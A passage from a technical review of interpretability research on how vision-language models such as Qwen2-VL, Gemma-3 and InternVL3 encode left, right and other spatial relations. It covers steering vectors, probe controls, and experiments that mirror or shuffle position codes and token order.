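Counting only corrected failures also ignores the right answers that amplification makes wrong. When the researchers tested all 440 COCO-spatial questions at a strength of 6, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy rose from 60.0% to 70.9%. Asking the model to reason step by step raised it further, to 75.2%, although this made more right answers wrong. Gemma's accuracy rose only from 52.7% to 53.6%, because amplification corrected 22.6% of its wrong answers but spoiled 18.5% of its right ones. An earlier workshop version, *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Reasoning in Vision–Language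 Models*, describes the method as improving performance on natural images. The revised paper claims only that it corrects failures, which fits the Gemma result better.

It is also unclear why amplification works. The method adds the same vector to every visual token, so the difference between a token on the left and one on the right does not change. Strengthening the layout would require pushing these tokens further apart. The added vector may instead make later layers respond more strongly to position in general. The strip exchanges are better evidence for the encoder's role because they change which side each token's information refers to.

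Still, the direction of the vector matters in most of these tests. Even in Pixtral, the vector corrected 12 of 44 failures on COCO-spatial at one fixed strength, compared with 1 for random directions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pixtral's language model gets little spatial information from its encoder.

The method also worked for other relations in the original What'sUp photographs. At one fixed strength, it corrected 68.2% of Qwen2-VL-2B's failures on "on" and "under" and 76.4% of its failures on front and behind, while random directions corrected 13.6% and 27.3%. For Gemma, the rate on "on" and "under" was 52.7%. But "on" was the right answer in 53 of Gemma's 55 failures, so a vector that only pushed the model toward "on" would have done just as well.

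Amplification can lower accuracy on questions unrelated to location. At a strength of 6, accuracy on seven other tests fell by up to 5 percentage points, and at a strength of 13, Qwen2-VL-2B lost 16 points on one of them. At a strength of 3, no test lost more than 2 points, and about three quarters of the benefit remained.

Directions learned from one set of images often worked on another. In Qwen2-VL-2B, a probe fitted to What'sUp composites corrected 48.1% of the horizontal failures on COCO-spatial, about as many as a probe fitted to COCO-spatial itself (47.2%). When the researchers matched "left" with "above" and "right" with "below", a probe for left and right corrected 33.3% of the vertical failures, compared with 35.2% for a vertical probe and 1.9% for random directions.

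Cui, Prakash and colleagues suggest that the two axes share a component that marks which object comes first and which comes second. The horizontal probe classified only 60% of the vertical object tokens correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, so any shared component is probably a small part of the information the probe uses. The result could also be explained if the added vector affected how the model uses position on any axis.

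## Whether a position probe reads a relation or a coordinate

A probe that labels a mug "left" may have found a relation in the hidden states, such as "left of the table", or just a coordinate, such as "in column 2 of the picture". The strips come from labels of this kind, and spatial IDs raise the same question. In most image sets that researchers use, an object's coordinate always agrees with its relation to the other object, so a high score could reflect either one.

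### How one object's column can give the answer

Suppose every picture has nine columns, the table is always in column 5, and the mug is in column 2 or 8. The rule "a column number less than 5 means left" gives the correct label every time without using the table. A probe that had learned only this rule would score 100%, even with the table removed from every picture.

A probe could label the left-right photographs in subset A of What'sUp from the target's coordinate alone. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou ran an object detector on these photographs and found that the centre of the reference object was always between 48% and 52% of the way across the picture. It moved by at most 0.8% of the picture's width between the two photographs of a pair. The target's side of the picture matched the published label in 101 of 102 pairs, and in the remaining pair, a pillow and a chair, the published labels are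 swapped. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou therefore don't count their own probe results on these photographs, 77% to 99%, as evidence that the encoders link two objects to their places.

Their other test removes this shortcut by swapping the positions of two pasted objects. ConvNeXt-CLIP, the encoder with the best probe result on What'sUp (99%), scored 54% on this test. Across all ten encoders, scores for left and right ranged from 46% to 59%.

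However, that test may be too hard. The label marks whether the first object is to the left of the second, but the probe receives only one vector for the whole image, without object names. Unless the first object differs from the second in some regular way, such as size, nothing in the probe's input identifies which object is first in a new picture of, say, a bus and a bicycle. The probe would then score about 50% even if the vector recorded the whole layout. A probe that reads each object's own tokens avoids this difficulty.

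Fixed positions are common in other studies too. Song and colleagues place their three shapes along a row or column of a 3-by-3 grid, so the left-hand shape is always in the left-hand column. Assouel and colleagues compare hidden states with the objects' coordinates on fixed grids, where an object's place in the order matches its coordinates. Kang and colleagues do vary both objects' positions, but they average over the second object's positions, so the resulting spatial ID mostly describes where the first object is in the picture.

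The same problem affects depth probes. According to *CueClash* (2026), a probe on the last token of an object's name predicted the object's depth with an R² of 0.88. But depth and vertical position in the image were so strongly correlated in these scenes that editing the hidden states couldn't show which one the model used.

### Two layouts that share a column

Shifting the whole arrangement sideways separates the two readings. In the first layout below, the objects are in columns 2 and 5, and in the second they are in columns 5 and 8:

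| Layout | Column of the object | Right label | Best guess from the column alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | left | left |
| First | 5 | right | right |
| Second | 5 | left | right |
| Second | 8 | right | right |

An object in column 5 is on the right in one layout and on the left in the other. A probe that reads only the column must get one of these two cases wrong, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%.

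Cui, Prakash and colleagues ran this test with three coloured squares in a row, which they shifted left or right. The last square of the left-hand layout was in the same place as the first square of the right-hand layout. The probe had to label the tokens of each square "left", "middle" or "right". A probe that used only the column could label at most five of the six cases correctly, so the limit rises to 5/6, or 83%.

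The researchers fitted one probe to both layouts at each layer of the vision encoder. They fitted another to the left-hand layout only and tested it on the right-hand one:

| Encoder layer | Gemma-3-4B, fitted to both | Gemma-3-4B, fitted to one and tested on the other | Qwen2-VL-7B, fitted to both | Qwen2-VL-7B, fitted to one and tested on the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.8% | 0% | 22.6% | 17% |
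| 5 | 92.4% | 1% | 81.3% | 48% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 2% | 99.9% | 49% |
| 15 | 99.6% | 10% | 99.4% | 36% |
| 20 | 98.0% | 8% | 99.2% | 59% |
| 25 | 94.7% | 9% | 98.4% | 60% |
| 30 | – | – | 99.9% | 33% |

By layer 10, the probes fitted to both layouts exceed 99% in both models, far above the limit of 83%. The tokens of the square in the shared place must therefore contain information about the rest of the picture.

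The probes fitted to one layout did much worse on the other, although they had labelled their own layout perfectly at every layer except Qwen2-VL's layer 0. Within a single layout, column and order always agree, so a probe fitted to it can rely on either. The failures on the other layout show that these probes relied at least partly on the column. Probes fitted to both layouts recovered the order from the same encoders, so the encoders' states contain both absolute position (the place in the picture) and relative position (the place in the row).

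The exact size of the drop is less informative, because two of the three places in the right-hand layout were new to the probe, and its answers there depend on how the fitted weights happen to extend to those columns. The clearest evidence is that the probe also mislabeled the square in the shared place.

Qwen2-VL's 17% at layer 0 is weak evidence about position, since that probe reached only 51% on its own training images. The score is below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because of the colours. Six colours allow 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 rows, which matches the total of 90 training and 30 test images. If red is on the left unusually often in the training images, it must be there unusually rarely in the test images, so a probe that had learned only colours would do worse than guessing.

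The probes fitted to both layouts could also succeed without reading a relation between squares. With two layouts, a probe needs only the column and whether the row as a whole is on the left or right of the picture. Empty space beside the shared square could reveal which side the row is on. More layouts, with varied gaps and margins, would make that shortcut less useful.

### Why Gemma-3's probe is perfect before any attention

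In the ordinary test with one fixed layout, a probe on Gemma-3's encoder already labels every held-out square correctly at layer 0. At that point a patch's vector is

*x* = *E*(patch) + *p*(row, column)

where *E* converts the patch's pixels into a vector and *p* is the learned position vector. As with the strips at this layer, the probe must be reading the patch's own column. Its score with both layouts, 80.8%, fits this explanation well, because it is just below the limit of 83%.

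Qwen2-VL's rotary code instead rotates the two vectors that determine how strongly patch *m* attends to patch *n*. In simplified form, the score is

score(*m*, *n*) = *q*ₘᵀ *R*(*n* − *m*) *k*ₙ

where *q* and *k* are those two vectors before rotation, and the rotation *R* depends only on the distance between the patches in rows and columns. At layer 0 no attention has taken place, so two red patches in different columns have identical vectors. The probe scores 29%, close to guessing. It rises to 91% at layer 5 and 100% at layer 10, as attention brings position into the vectors.

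A model with a position code based on distances can still represent absolute position. For example, a patch at the left edge has no patches to its left, so attention can treat it differently from a patch in the middle. This probably explains why Qwen2-VL's probes also failed to transfer fully to the shifted layout. A probe that uses only the column could reach the model's 81.3% for both layouts at layer 5, so the accuracy alone shows relative position in Qwen2-VL only from layer 10.

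### Copying states between shifted layouts

Cui, Prakash and colleagues also tested which kind of position affects the answer. They asked for the colour of the square at one end of the row, and replaced the strips for the two outer squares with strips from an image in which the row was shifted and reversed. Suppose the original has red, green and blue squares in places 3, 4 and 5, and the other image has blue, green and red squares in places 1, 2 and 3. The model has to name the rightmost square:

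| Information in the visual tokens | Red | Green | Blue | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image, before the exchange | place 3, first | place 4, second | place 5, third | blue |
| After the exchange, absolute position | place 3 | place 4 | place 1 | green |
| After the exchange, relative position | third | second | first | red |

When the researchers exchanged the strips in the encoder's output, Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Gemma-3-4B assigned substantial probability to both "green" and "red". This agrees with the probes and also shows that the language model responds to both kinds of position. As in the earlier strip exchanges, Gemma-3 with squares in a column was an exception. The probabilities are averages over many image pairs, so they don't show whether the two kinds of position compete within a single answer or each determine the answer for different pairs.

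The researchers then removed the encoder's layout and repeated the test on the order the language model builds itself. This time, nearly all the probability went to the answer based on relative position. Shifting the row can't show whether the language model gets this order from comparing the objects or from token order, because the left-hand square's tokens come first within each row of tokens in either layout.

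### Controls for a position probe

A sound probe needs several controls, because each one rules out a different explanation. Most of them can't detect a probe that uses only the target's column:

| Control | What it checks | Detects a column-only probe? |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | whether the probe can score well without a real pattern | no |
| Orthogonal axis | whether the left-right signal is specific to that axis | no |
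| Objects not used in fitting | whether the probe depends on particular colours or objects | no |
| Layouts not used in fitting | whether the probe depends on particular places | yes |
| Input layer or untrained model | whether the position code alone is enough | only if the encoder adds position at the input |
| Labels shuffled within each column | whether the probe finds anything beyond the column | yes |
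| Difference between the two objects' states | whether the model stores their positions on a common scale | no |

The use of control tasks goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, who studied language models. They gave every word a random part of speech, such as "noun" for every occurrence of one word and "verb" for every occurrence of another. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang define

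selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's high score is weaker evidence about the language model because the network could learn almost any labels, which is one reason to prefer linear probes.

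*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such a control differs too much from the real task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences, but it always has the same label in the control task, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. A control for position should therefore randomise the labels in a way that matches the suspected shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes rely on position in models that write out their reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying states from early in the reasoning works more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state comes. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles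 the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

For images, the equivalent is to shuffle "left" and "right" among objects in the same column. In the fixed-table example, every mug in column 2 has the label "left", so shuffling changes nothing and the control also scores 100%. The selectivity is zero, which reveals the confound. With the two shifted layouts, objects in column 5 have both labels, so a probe needs information besides the column to tell "left" from "right".

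Shuffled labels and the orthogonal axis are still useful controls for other errors. Song and colleagues found that location labels were much harder to predict after shuffling, and that a direction at right angles to the left-right one gave near-chance results. Kang and colleagues found that moving a spatial ID sideways in LLaVA changed answers about left and right but not about above and below. These results show that the signals are specific to an axis, but that would be true whether they encoded a relation or a coordinate.

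New images from the same generator are a weak test of whether a probe generalises. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou trained small attention networks on 47,000 examples with pasted objects, giving each network the patch features, their coordinates and the object names. The networks scored 98% to 100% on new examples of the same kind, but 29 of the 30 scored between 45% and 59% on What'sUp.

The input-layer baseline would have revealed the problem in Gemma-3, since the probe was already perfect at that layer. An untrained encoder with a random vector for each position would probably pass the fixed-layout test too, because the probe only needs the vectors for different columns to differ. The baseline is less informative for Qwen2-VL because its input contains no position information, so a rise in probe accuracy in later layers could reflect coordinates, relations or both.

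Subtracting the two objects' states is a different kind of test. Song and colleagues calculate

*m* = (*h*ₜ − *h*ᵣ) · *v*

where *h*ₜ and *h*ᵣ are the hidden states for the target and reference after removing each object type's average, and *v* is the direction from left to right. A positive value means that the target is on the right. If the states contained only columns, this would still work in every layout, since 5 − 2 is positive and 5 − 8 is negative. The signs predicted the relation with consistently high accuracy, so the two positions are on a common scale. But the researchers performed the subtraction, and the result doesn't show that the model does so.

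Min and colleagues instead subtract the final token's state for the original question from its state for the question with the roles reversed. This cancels most of the visual content, but reversing the roles makes a different object the target, so the target's coordinate changes along with the relation. The final token's state may also already contain the answer word. The probe could therefore be detecting the relation, the coordinate or the answer word.

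A probe that fails also needs a control, because it may have had too little data. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou added an artificial label, about as strong as the left-right signal they were looking for, to the same image vectors. Even when the label depended on a combination of two added signals, their nonlinear probes recovered it at least 97.8% of the time. The same kinds of probe stayed near chance on left and right, so a lack of data can't easily explain that result.

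### A design that separates relation from coordinate

A better test would fix one object while fitting the probe and the other while testing it. The probe would read only the target's hidden states, which avoids any doubt about which object to locate:

| Stage | Target's column | Reference's column | Right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting | 5 | 3 | right |
| Fitting | 5 | 7 | left |
| Testing | 7 | 5 | right |
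| Testing | 3 | 5 | left |

The possible explanations then predict different scores:

| Information in the target's state | Fitting images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Target's column only | 50% | 50% |
| Reference's column only | 100% | 50% |
| Whether the pair is on the left or right of the picture | 100% | 0% |
| Target's position relative to the reference | 100% | 100% |

The probe would also score about 50% on the test images if the state held the two columns without comparing them, because the target's column is the same in every image used to fit the probe.

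A low test score could also occur because the target's tokens are in columns that the probe has not seen, as in the shifted-layout experiment. Researchers could reduce this problem by first subtracting the target's state in a picture where it appears alone in the same column. They should also repeat the test with the two stages swapped, use many more columns and gaps, and add a third object on a random side. Without the third object, a probe could succeed by detecting that something is to the left of the target, without identifying what that object is.

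Existing images would be enough for a first attempt. The original What'sUp photographs already have the reference in the centre, and cropping them around the target would supply the other half of the design. The images that Kang and colleagues made for spatial IDs include the necessary arrangements in three of their four columns. Researchers could use these images to run the test on the target's visual tokens and on its name in the question.

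Test scores near 100% in both directions, with scores near 50% at the input layer, would be strong evidence that the target's state encodes the relation. If the test scores stayed near 50% but the difference between the two objects' states still predicted the answer in every layout, the model would more likely be storing a coordinate for each object and comparing them in a later step.

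## Which position signal carries left and right: encoder code, position ids, token order or tiling

A vision-language model can locate an object using several position signals, which all indicate the same place in an ordinary photograph. Researchers can separate these signals by changing one without moving any pixels. The results suggest that models tell left from right mainly by the vision encoder's position code, at least when the encoder processes the whole picture without tiling it.

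### How the encoder marks rows and columns

InternVL3's learned code is a table with one vector for each position in a 32-by-32 grid of patches. Mirroring this code means giving the patch in column *c* the vector for column 31 − *c*.

Qwen2.5-VL's rotary code rotates pairs of numbers in the attention vectors, some by an angle proportional to the patch's row and others by an angle proportional to its column. For one column pair, the contribution to the attention from a patch in column *m* to a patch in column *n* is proportional to

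cos((*n* − *m*)θ + φ)

where θ is the angle per column and φ is the angle between the two patches' pairs before rotation. With θ = 0.1 and φ = 0.5, a patch nine columns to the right contributes cos(1.4) = 0.17, and a patch nine columns to the left contributes cos(−0.4) = 0.92. If φ were 0, the two would be equal, so the direction depends on the learned content as well as the rotation. Mirroring the column numbers reverses the sign of *n* − *m* for every pair of patches.

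Qwen3-VL's encoder uses both kinds of position code. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) splits attention under the rotary code into horizontal and vertical parts and links the horizontal part to left-right judgments.

### How the language model numbers the tokens

In InternVL3's running count, the token in row 8 and column 3 of a 16-by-16 grid is number 131, counting from 0. Qwen2.5-VL gives each token separate ids for time, height and width, so the row and column remain distinct. *MCA-LLaVA* (2025) criticises the running count for ignoring the two-dimensional layout, which makes two vertical neighbours look as far apart as two tokens at opposite ends of a row.

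Both models turn these ids into rotations too, with fast and slow pairs. Qwen2.5-VL's published settings give each attention head 64 pairs, and pair *k* turns by 1,000,000^(−*k*/64) radians per step. The first 16 pairs encode time, the next 24 encode height, and the last 24, which are the slowest, encode width. The fastest width pair, *k* = 40, turns by 0.000178 radians per column. Across an image 36 tokens wide, that adds up to 0.0062 radians, about a third of a degree. The fastest height pair turns about 178 times as far per row.

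Qwen2.5-VL's width ids therefore provide very little information about where a token is within a picture. *Revisiting Multimodal Positional Encoding in Vision–Language Models* (2025) lists restricted frequencies as a common fault of such designs. Qwen3-VL interleaves the three axes, so each has both high- and low-frequency pairs.

### Row order, tiles and thumbnails

In the usual row-by-row order, the token in row *r* and column *c* of a 16-by-16 grid is at place 16*r* + *c* in the sequence, so the token one step to the right comes 1 place later, and the token one step down comes 16 places later.

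Tiling changes this arithmetic. By default, InternVL3 cuts an image into up to 12 tiles and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. Each tile and the thumbnail take 256 tokens, so one image can take up to 13 × 256 = 3,328 tokens. With two tiles side by side, the last token in row *r* of the left tile is at place 16*r* + 15 in the token sequence, and its neighbour across the seam is at place 256 + 16*r*, which is 241 places later.

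| Arrangement of the tokens | Step right | Step right across the seam | Step down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-by-16 tile | 1 | – | 16 |
| Two tiles side by side, one after the other | 1 | 241 | 16 |
| The same two tiles joined into long rows, with a line-break token after each | 1 | 1 | 33 |
| One grid 32 tokens wide, without tiles | 1 | 1 | 32 |

InternVL's public code sends the tiles one after another, with the thumbnail last and no line breaks. LLaVA-NeXT's code puts the thumbnail first, then joins the tiles into long rows that each end in a learned line-break token. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL resize the image but keep it as one grid, so there are no tile boundaries.

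When two tiles are stacked, a step down across the seam is 16 places in the token sequence, the same as a step down within a tile. In a two-by-two block of tiles, a step down across the seam is 272 places.

Encoding tiles separately can also make the encoder's position codes misleading. Suppose a cup is in column 12 of the left tile and a plate is in column 3 of the right tile. In the whole picture they are in columns 12 and 19, so the cup is on the left. But the encoder's codes place the cup towards the right of its tile and the plate towards the left of its own. A model that compared only these codes would give the wrong answer, so it also needs the thumbnail, the tile order or the position ids.

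### Which object can have seen the other

Attention in most language models runs only backwards, so token order also determines which object's tokens can attend to the other's. If a lamp is entirely above a rug, its tokens come first, and the rug tokens can attend to them but not the reverse.

Objects side by side in one tile are nearly symmetrical in token order. If a cup on the left and a plate on the right both fill rows 6 to 9, the cup's tokens in row 7 can attend to the plate's tokens in row 6, and only the cup's top row comes before the whole plate. A small vertical offset can outweigh the horizontal order. A cup token in row 8, column 3 is at position 131 in the sequence, and a plate token in row 8, column 12 is at position 140. Moving the plate up one row puts its token at position 124, before the cup token, although the plate is still on the right.

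Sending the left and right tiles one after the other makes a left-right pair behave like an above-below pair, because all of the left tile's tokens come before the right tile's, whatever the objects' heights. The encoder processes the tiles separately, so it can't pass information between them. If the thumbnail comes last, the left tile's tokens therefore contain no information about the right object at any layer.

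A probe could pick up any of these regularities instead of a spatial relation. A probe fitted to "above" and "below" might detect whether a token has attended to another object, and one fitted to objects in neighbouring tiles might detect which tile came first. A left-right probe fitted to single-tile pictures would probably reverse the cup and plate on either side of the seam, although the hidden states might encode the layout correctly elsewhere.

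### Mirroring one signal at a time

Cui, Yang and colleagues tested the signals directly on 383 two-option left-right questions from CV-Bench, a benchmark that uses everyday photographs. First they recorded each model's answers for the photograph and its mirror image. Then, using the original photograph, they mirrored only the encoder's column numbers and checked whether the model gave the answer it had given for the mirror image.

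In a separate run, they mirrored only the language model's width ids. For this edit they counted changed answers among the questions that the model had answered correctly for both the photograph and its mirror image:

| Model | Original answer matches mirror-image answer | Same, after mirroring the encoder's width code | Answers changed by mirroring the language model's width ids |
|---|---|---|---|
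| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 6.3% | 89.6% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-2B | 19.8% | 84.3% | 2.5% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 93.2% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 46.0% | 87.5% | 0.5% |

Mirroring the encoder's code is almost the same as moving every patch to the opposite side, so a large effect is unsurprising. The pixels inside each patch, the language model's position ids and the token order all still matched the original photograph, but the experiment shows that they did little to correct the effect.

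The reverse test gave a consistent result. When the researchers mirrored the photograph but restored the original column numbers, the answer moved away from the mirror-image answer on 84.1% of questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 91.4% for Qwen3-VL-4B and 76.0% for InternVL3-2B.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B is a poor test case because it often answers "left" whatever the image shows. Mirroring the code changed all of its correct "right" answers but only 62.2% of its correct "left" answers, so part of the effect was the model defaulting to "left".

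The strength of the null result for the ids depends on the model. In Qwen2.5-VL, mirroring the width ids changes no rotation by more than 0.0062 radians, so the edit could hardly have affected the answers. In InternVL3-2B, the same edit changes the rotations by 0.32 radians on average, yet nearly all answers stay the same. Qwen3-VL-4B adds support because its width ids also use fast-rotating pairs.

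To test token order by itself, the researchers moved each visual token to its horizontally mirrored place in the sequence but kept its position ids unchanged. This changed 2.3% of all left-right answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 2.9% in the 7B model. Reversing the order of the rows, which should not affect left and right, changed 3.7% and 4.4% of these answers. Among questions answered correctly both ways, the horizontal reordering changed 2.0% of the answers in InternVL3-2B and 0.3% in Qwen3-VL-4B.

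When the researchers removed the encoder's width code, the language model's weak contribution seemed to come mainly from token order in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. On the 47 questions that this model still answered correctly both ways, mirroring the order alone changed about 12 answers, and mirroring the ids alone changed 3. In InternVL3-2B, the same tests changed 13 and 9 of 44 answers. The weak effect of Qwen's ids fits their slow rotation. A contribution from the language model is most likely to show on these questions, so these rates don't apply to ordinary questions.

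Most of the encoder's effect in Qwen2.5-VL-7B comes from the four of its 32 layers in which patches attend across the whole image. In the other 28, patches attend only within small windows. Mirroring the position code in the four full-image layers changed 95.4% of the answers that were correct both ways, the same as mirroring it in all 32 layers. Mirroring it in the last layer alone changed 72.5%, and mirroring it in the 28 windowed layers together changed 6.7%. Because the encoder applies the rotation again in each layer, these results show which layers' rotations affect the answers, but not where the model first represents direction.

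### How much of the effect is disruption

When a question has only two possible answers, any edit that confuses the model can produce the mirror-image answer. Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore tried other rearrangements of the column numbers. One shifted them by half the width of the grid, so in a grid 16 columns wide, column 3 becomes column 11 and column 12 becomes column 4. This shift changed between 77.6% and 84.0% of the answers, nearly as many as mirroring did.

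The shift reverses the order of any two objects on opposite sides of the midline, so it isn't a neutral control. Two objects on the same side keep their order but move to the other half of the picture, for example from columns 2 and 6 to columns 10 and 14. A model that relied on the order would keep its answer for such a pair, and one that relied only on the target's half of the picture would change it. InternVL3-2B changed 96.8% of its answers when the order stayed the same and 82.6% when it was reversed, which fits reliance on the target's half better. The other three models changed their answers 27 to 50 percentage points more often when the order was reversed.

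Random permutations of the columns give a fairer comparison, because about half of them reverse any given pair. For questions in which the researchers could locate both objects, the shares of changed answers were about as follows:

| Model | Random permutation that keeps the order | Random permutation that reverses the order | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 31% | 62% | 96% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 17% | 45% | 94% |
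| InternVL3-2B | 44% | 70% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 42% | 61% | 84% |

The order made a difference of 19 to 31 points, so the permutations did more than disrupt the models. But this gap doesn't prove that the models compare two objects, because a permutation that reverses the order also tends to move the target to the other half of the picture. A random permutation can also scatter the columns of a wide object, so the object's centre is only a rough guide to where the code places it. Cui, Yang and colleagues carried out this analysis after seeing the main results.

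What'sUp allows a stricter test because it has four options. In subset A, mirroring the encoder's code changed at least 99.0% of the left-right answers that were correct both ways. Between 72.1% and 94.9% became the opposite direction, and most of the rest became "on" or "under". Of the answers that random permutations changed in the Qwen models, only 3% to 39% became the opposite direction, compared with the 33% expected from a random choice among the other three options. For the half-grid shift, the share was 67% to 97% across all four models. An orderly rearrangement of the columns therefore usually reverses the answer, while scrambling them mostly produces other errors.

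The mirrored code affects box drawing as well as multiple-choice answers. When asked to draw a box around an object described by its side, such as "the dog on the left", Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the box it would give for the mirrored photograph in 57.3% of 131 cases, compared with 3.8% without the edit. After the edit, the two Qwen2.5-VL models could no longer read single printed words, although about a third of their attempts began with the word's last letters in reverse. Their counting accuracy also fell, by 15.6 and 18.3 points.

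### Above, below, "on" and "under"

Vertical relations depend less clearly on the encoder's code. Mirroring its row numbers changed between 45.5% and 69.8% of the above-below answers in CV-Bench that were correct both ways, but with two options, guessing could produce a rate near 50%. The mirror changed more answers than other rearrangements of the rows did, by 20 percentage points in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 27 in InternVL3-2B. The 10-point difference in Qwen2.5-VL-3B could be due to chance.

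Token order may matter more for above and below than for left and right. Reversing the order of the rows changed 16.9% of above-below answers in Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 18.7% in the 7B model. However, sending the tokens column by column, which doesn't turn the picture upside down, still changed 15.4% in the 7B model. Most of the effect in that model could therefore come from the unfamiliar order.

In What'sUp, mirroring the encoder's row numbers changed between 77.9% and 83.8% of the "on" and "under" answers, so these answers depend on position, though they may depend on content too. Cui, Yang and colleagues turned the photographs upside down but gave each patch its original row number. On photographs that a model had answered correctly in both orientations, keeping the original row numbers returned 66.2% of InternVL3-2B's "on" and "under" answers to the original answer, compared with 91.3% of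 its left-right answers in the horizontal version of the test. In the two Qwen2.5-VL models, the difference was under 10 points and could be due to chance.

One possible reason is that contact between a mug and a table is visible in the patches, while nothing about a mug's appearance shows that it is left of a table. The token rows also entered the language model in reverse order in this test, so token order could also be a cause.

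The row numbers also influence judgments of depth. Mirroring them changed 43.9% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers about which object was closer or farther, compared with 19.7% for the column numbers and 6.1% for the language model's height ids. Mirroring the row numbers changed 51.0% of the answers that treated the higher object as the farther one, but only 17.2% of the answers that went against this rule. Randomly rearranging the rows had a similar but weaker effect, so the rule depends on an intact row code, but mirroring doesn't specifically reverse it.

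### Removing positions in What'sUp

An earlier study removed or scrambled positions instead of mirroring them. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, set the row or column numbers to zero, or shuffled them, in the encoder or the language model. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on subset A of What'sUp, with 103 photographs for each relation:

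| Numbers set to zero | Left | Right | On | Under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7% | 91.3% | 100% | 83.5% |
| Encoder's columns | 1.0% | 1.0% | 35.9% | 54.4% |
| Encoder's rows | 46.6% | 78.6% | 32.0% | 29.1% |
| Language model's columns | 60.2% | 90.3% | 98.1% | 79.6% |
| Language model's rows | 45.6% | 91.3% | 100% | 82.5% |

The encoder's code is clearly necessary. A score of 1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the model must have avoided "left" and "right" when they were correct, not just confused them. Removing the columns also cut this model's accuracy on "on" from 100% to 35.9%, which doesn't fit well with Zhang and colleagues' description of the two axes as strongly separated. Their results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B fit it better. With its encoder's columns shuffled, that model scored 48.5% on "left" and 47.6% on "right", about what guessing between the two would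 give, and still scored 92.2% on "on".

Shuffling LLaVA-OneVision's row numbers lowered accuracy on "front" to 44.1% and on "behind" to 40.2%, while accuracy on left and right in the same photographs stayed at 95.1%. This is further evidence that models use height in the picture to judge depth.

The study's evidence about the language model is less clear. Shuffling Qwen2.5-VL's width ids lowered its accuracy on two-object questions about COCO photographs from 86.4% to 76.4%, a larger effect than Cui, Yang and colleagues found by mirroring them. The shuffling also scrambled the ids of the words in the question, so the loss may not be due to the image ids. When Zhang and colleagues scrambled all three ids of every token, accuracy fell to near zero even on questions about objects' attributes. The model had stopped working, so this result is not evidence about spatial relations in particular.

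Some of the labels are also unreliable. According to the legend, edits without an asterisk affect only the text tokens, but in the text, one of them changes the visual tokens. The summary table swaps the single-image results for zeroing and shuffling the encoder's code in Qwen2.5-VL. The detailed tables are more reliable because they agree with each other.

One of the unclear edits gives every token the last token's position id. This lowered LLaVA-OneVision's What'sUp score from 98.7% to 0%, while giving every token the first token's id left it at 97.8%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last position is special because the thumbnail comes last. This explanation is doubtful because the thumbnail comes first in the public LLaVA code.

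The third model, Mono-InternVL-2B, has no separate pretrained vision encoder. Scrambling its language model's position ids lowered its What'sUp score by 27.9 points, while scrambling its visual position code lowered it by 15.0. The encoder's dominance may therefore depend on how a model is built, though this model's score started at only 37.5%.

### Shuffling the tokens in LLaVA-1.5

The main evidence on whether token order matters comes from LLaVA-1.5. In *Beyond Semantics*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) shuffled its visual tokens before they entered the language model. Accuracy barely changed on the two-dimensional part of CV-Bench, from 56.59% to 56.26%, and fell from 61.36% to 58.62% on GQA. They concluded that the model treats an image much like a bag of tokens, in which order hardly matters.

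Each shuffled token still carries whatever position information the encoder gave it, so we would also expect the loss to be small if that information were enough. But CV-Bench is a weak test of this, because its two-dimensional part has more questions about counting (788) than about relations (650), and LLaVA-1.5 had little accuracy to lose. Qi and colleagues also retrained the model with fewer visual tokens. Even with one token in place of 576, which leaves no order to use, accuracy on GQA, CV-Bench and POPE (a test of whether an object is present) fell by no more than 8.5%.

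Cui, Yang and colleagues therefore built a synthetic test of 500 images with two to six coloured shapes and 3,000 questions, such as whether the circle is below the square. Within each group of images, only the objects' positions vary, so a model can't guess the layout from which objects usually appear together. They report that shuffling the tokens sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on this test, which would be hard to explain if the language model did not use token positions.

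A random shuffle separates ids and order from content, but it also scatters each object's patches, which could make a circle harder to tell from a square. The model may get left and right from the encoder and still need neighbouring tokens to recognise a shape. LLaVA-1.5 is also older than the models that Cui, Yang and colleagues tested. Mirroring its token order on the synthetic images would show whether the answers reverse or just become less accurate. *TIVS* (2026) separates the effect of changing order from that of changing content, but its main experiments use POPE, where left and right don't matter.

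Qi and colleagues attribute the weak effect of token order to the length of the visual token vectors, which are typically ten to a hundred times as long as those of words. In their derivation, long vectors make attention scores too large, the model learns to reduce the scores, and the position ids lose influence. This assumes that a longer token vector produces proportionally longer attention vectors, but LLaVA's language model rescales each token before computing attention, which removes that direct effect. Retraining with shorter visual vectors still raised CV-Bench accuracy by 3.3 points, so vector length may matter for another reason.

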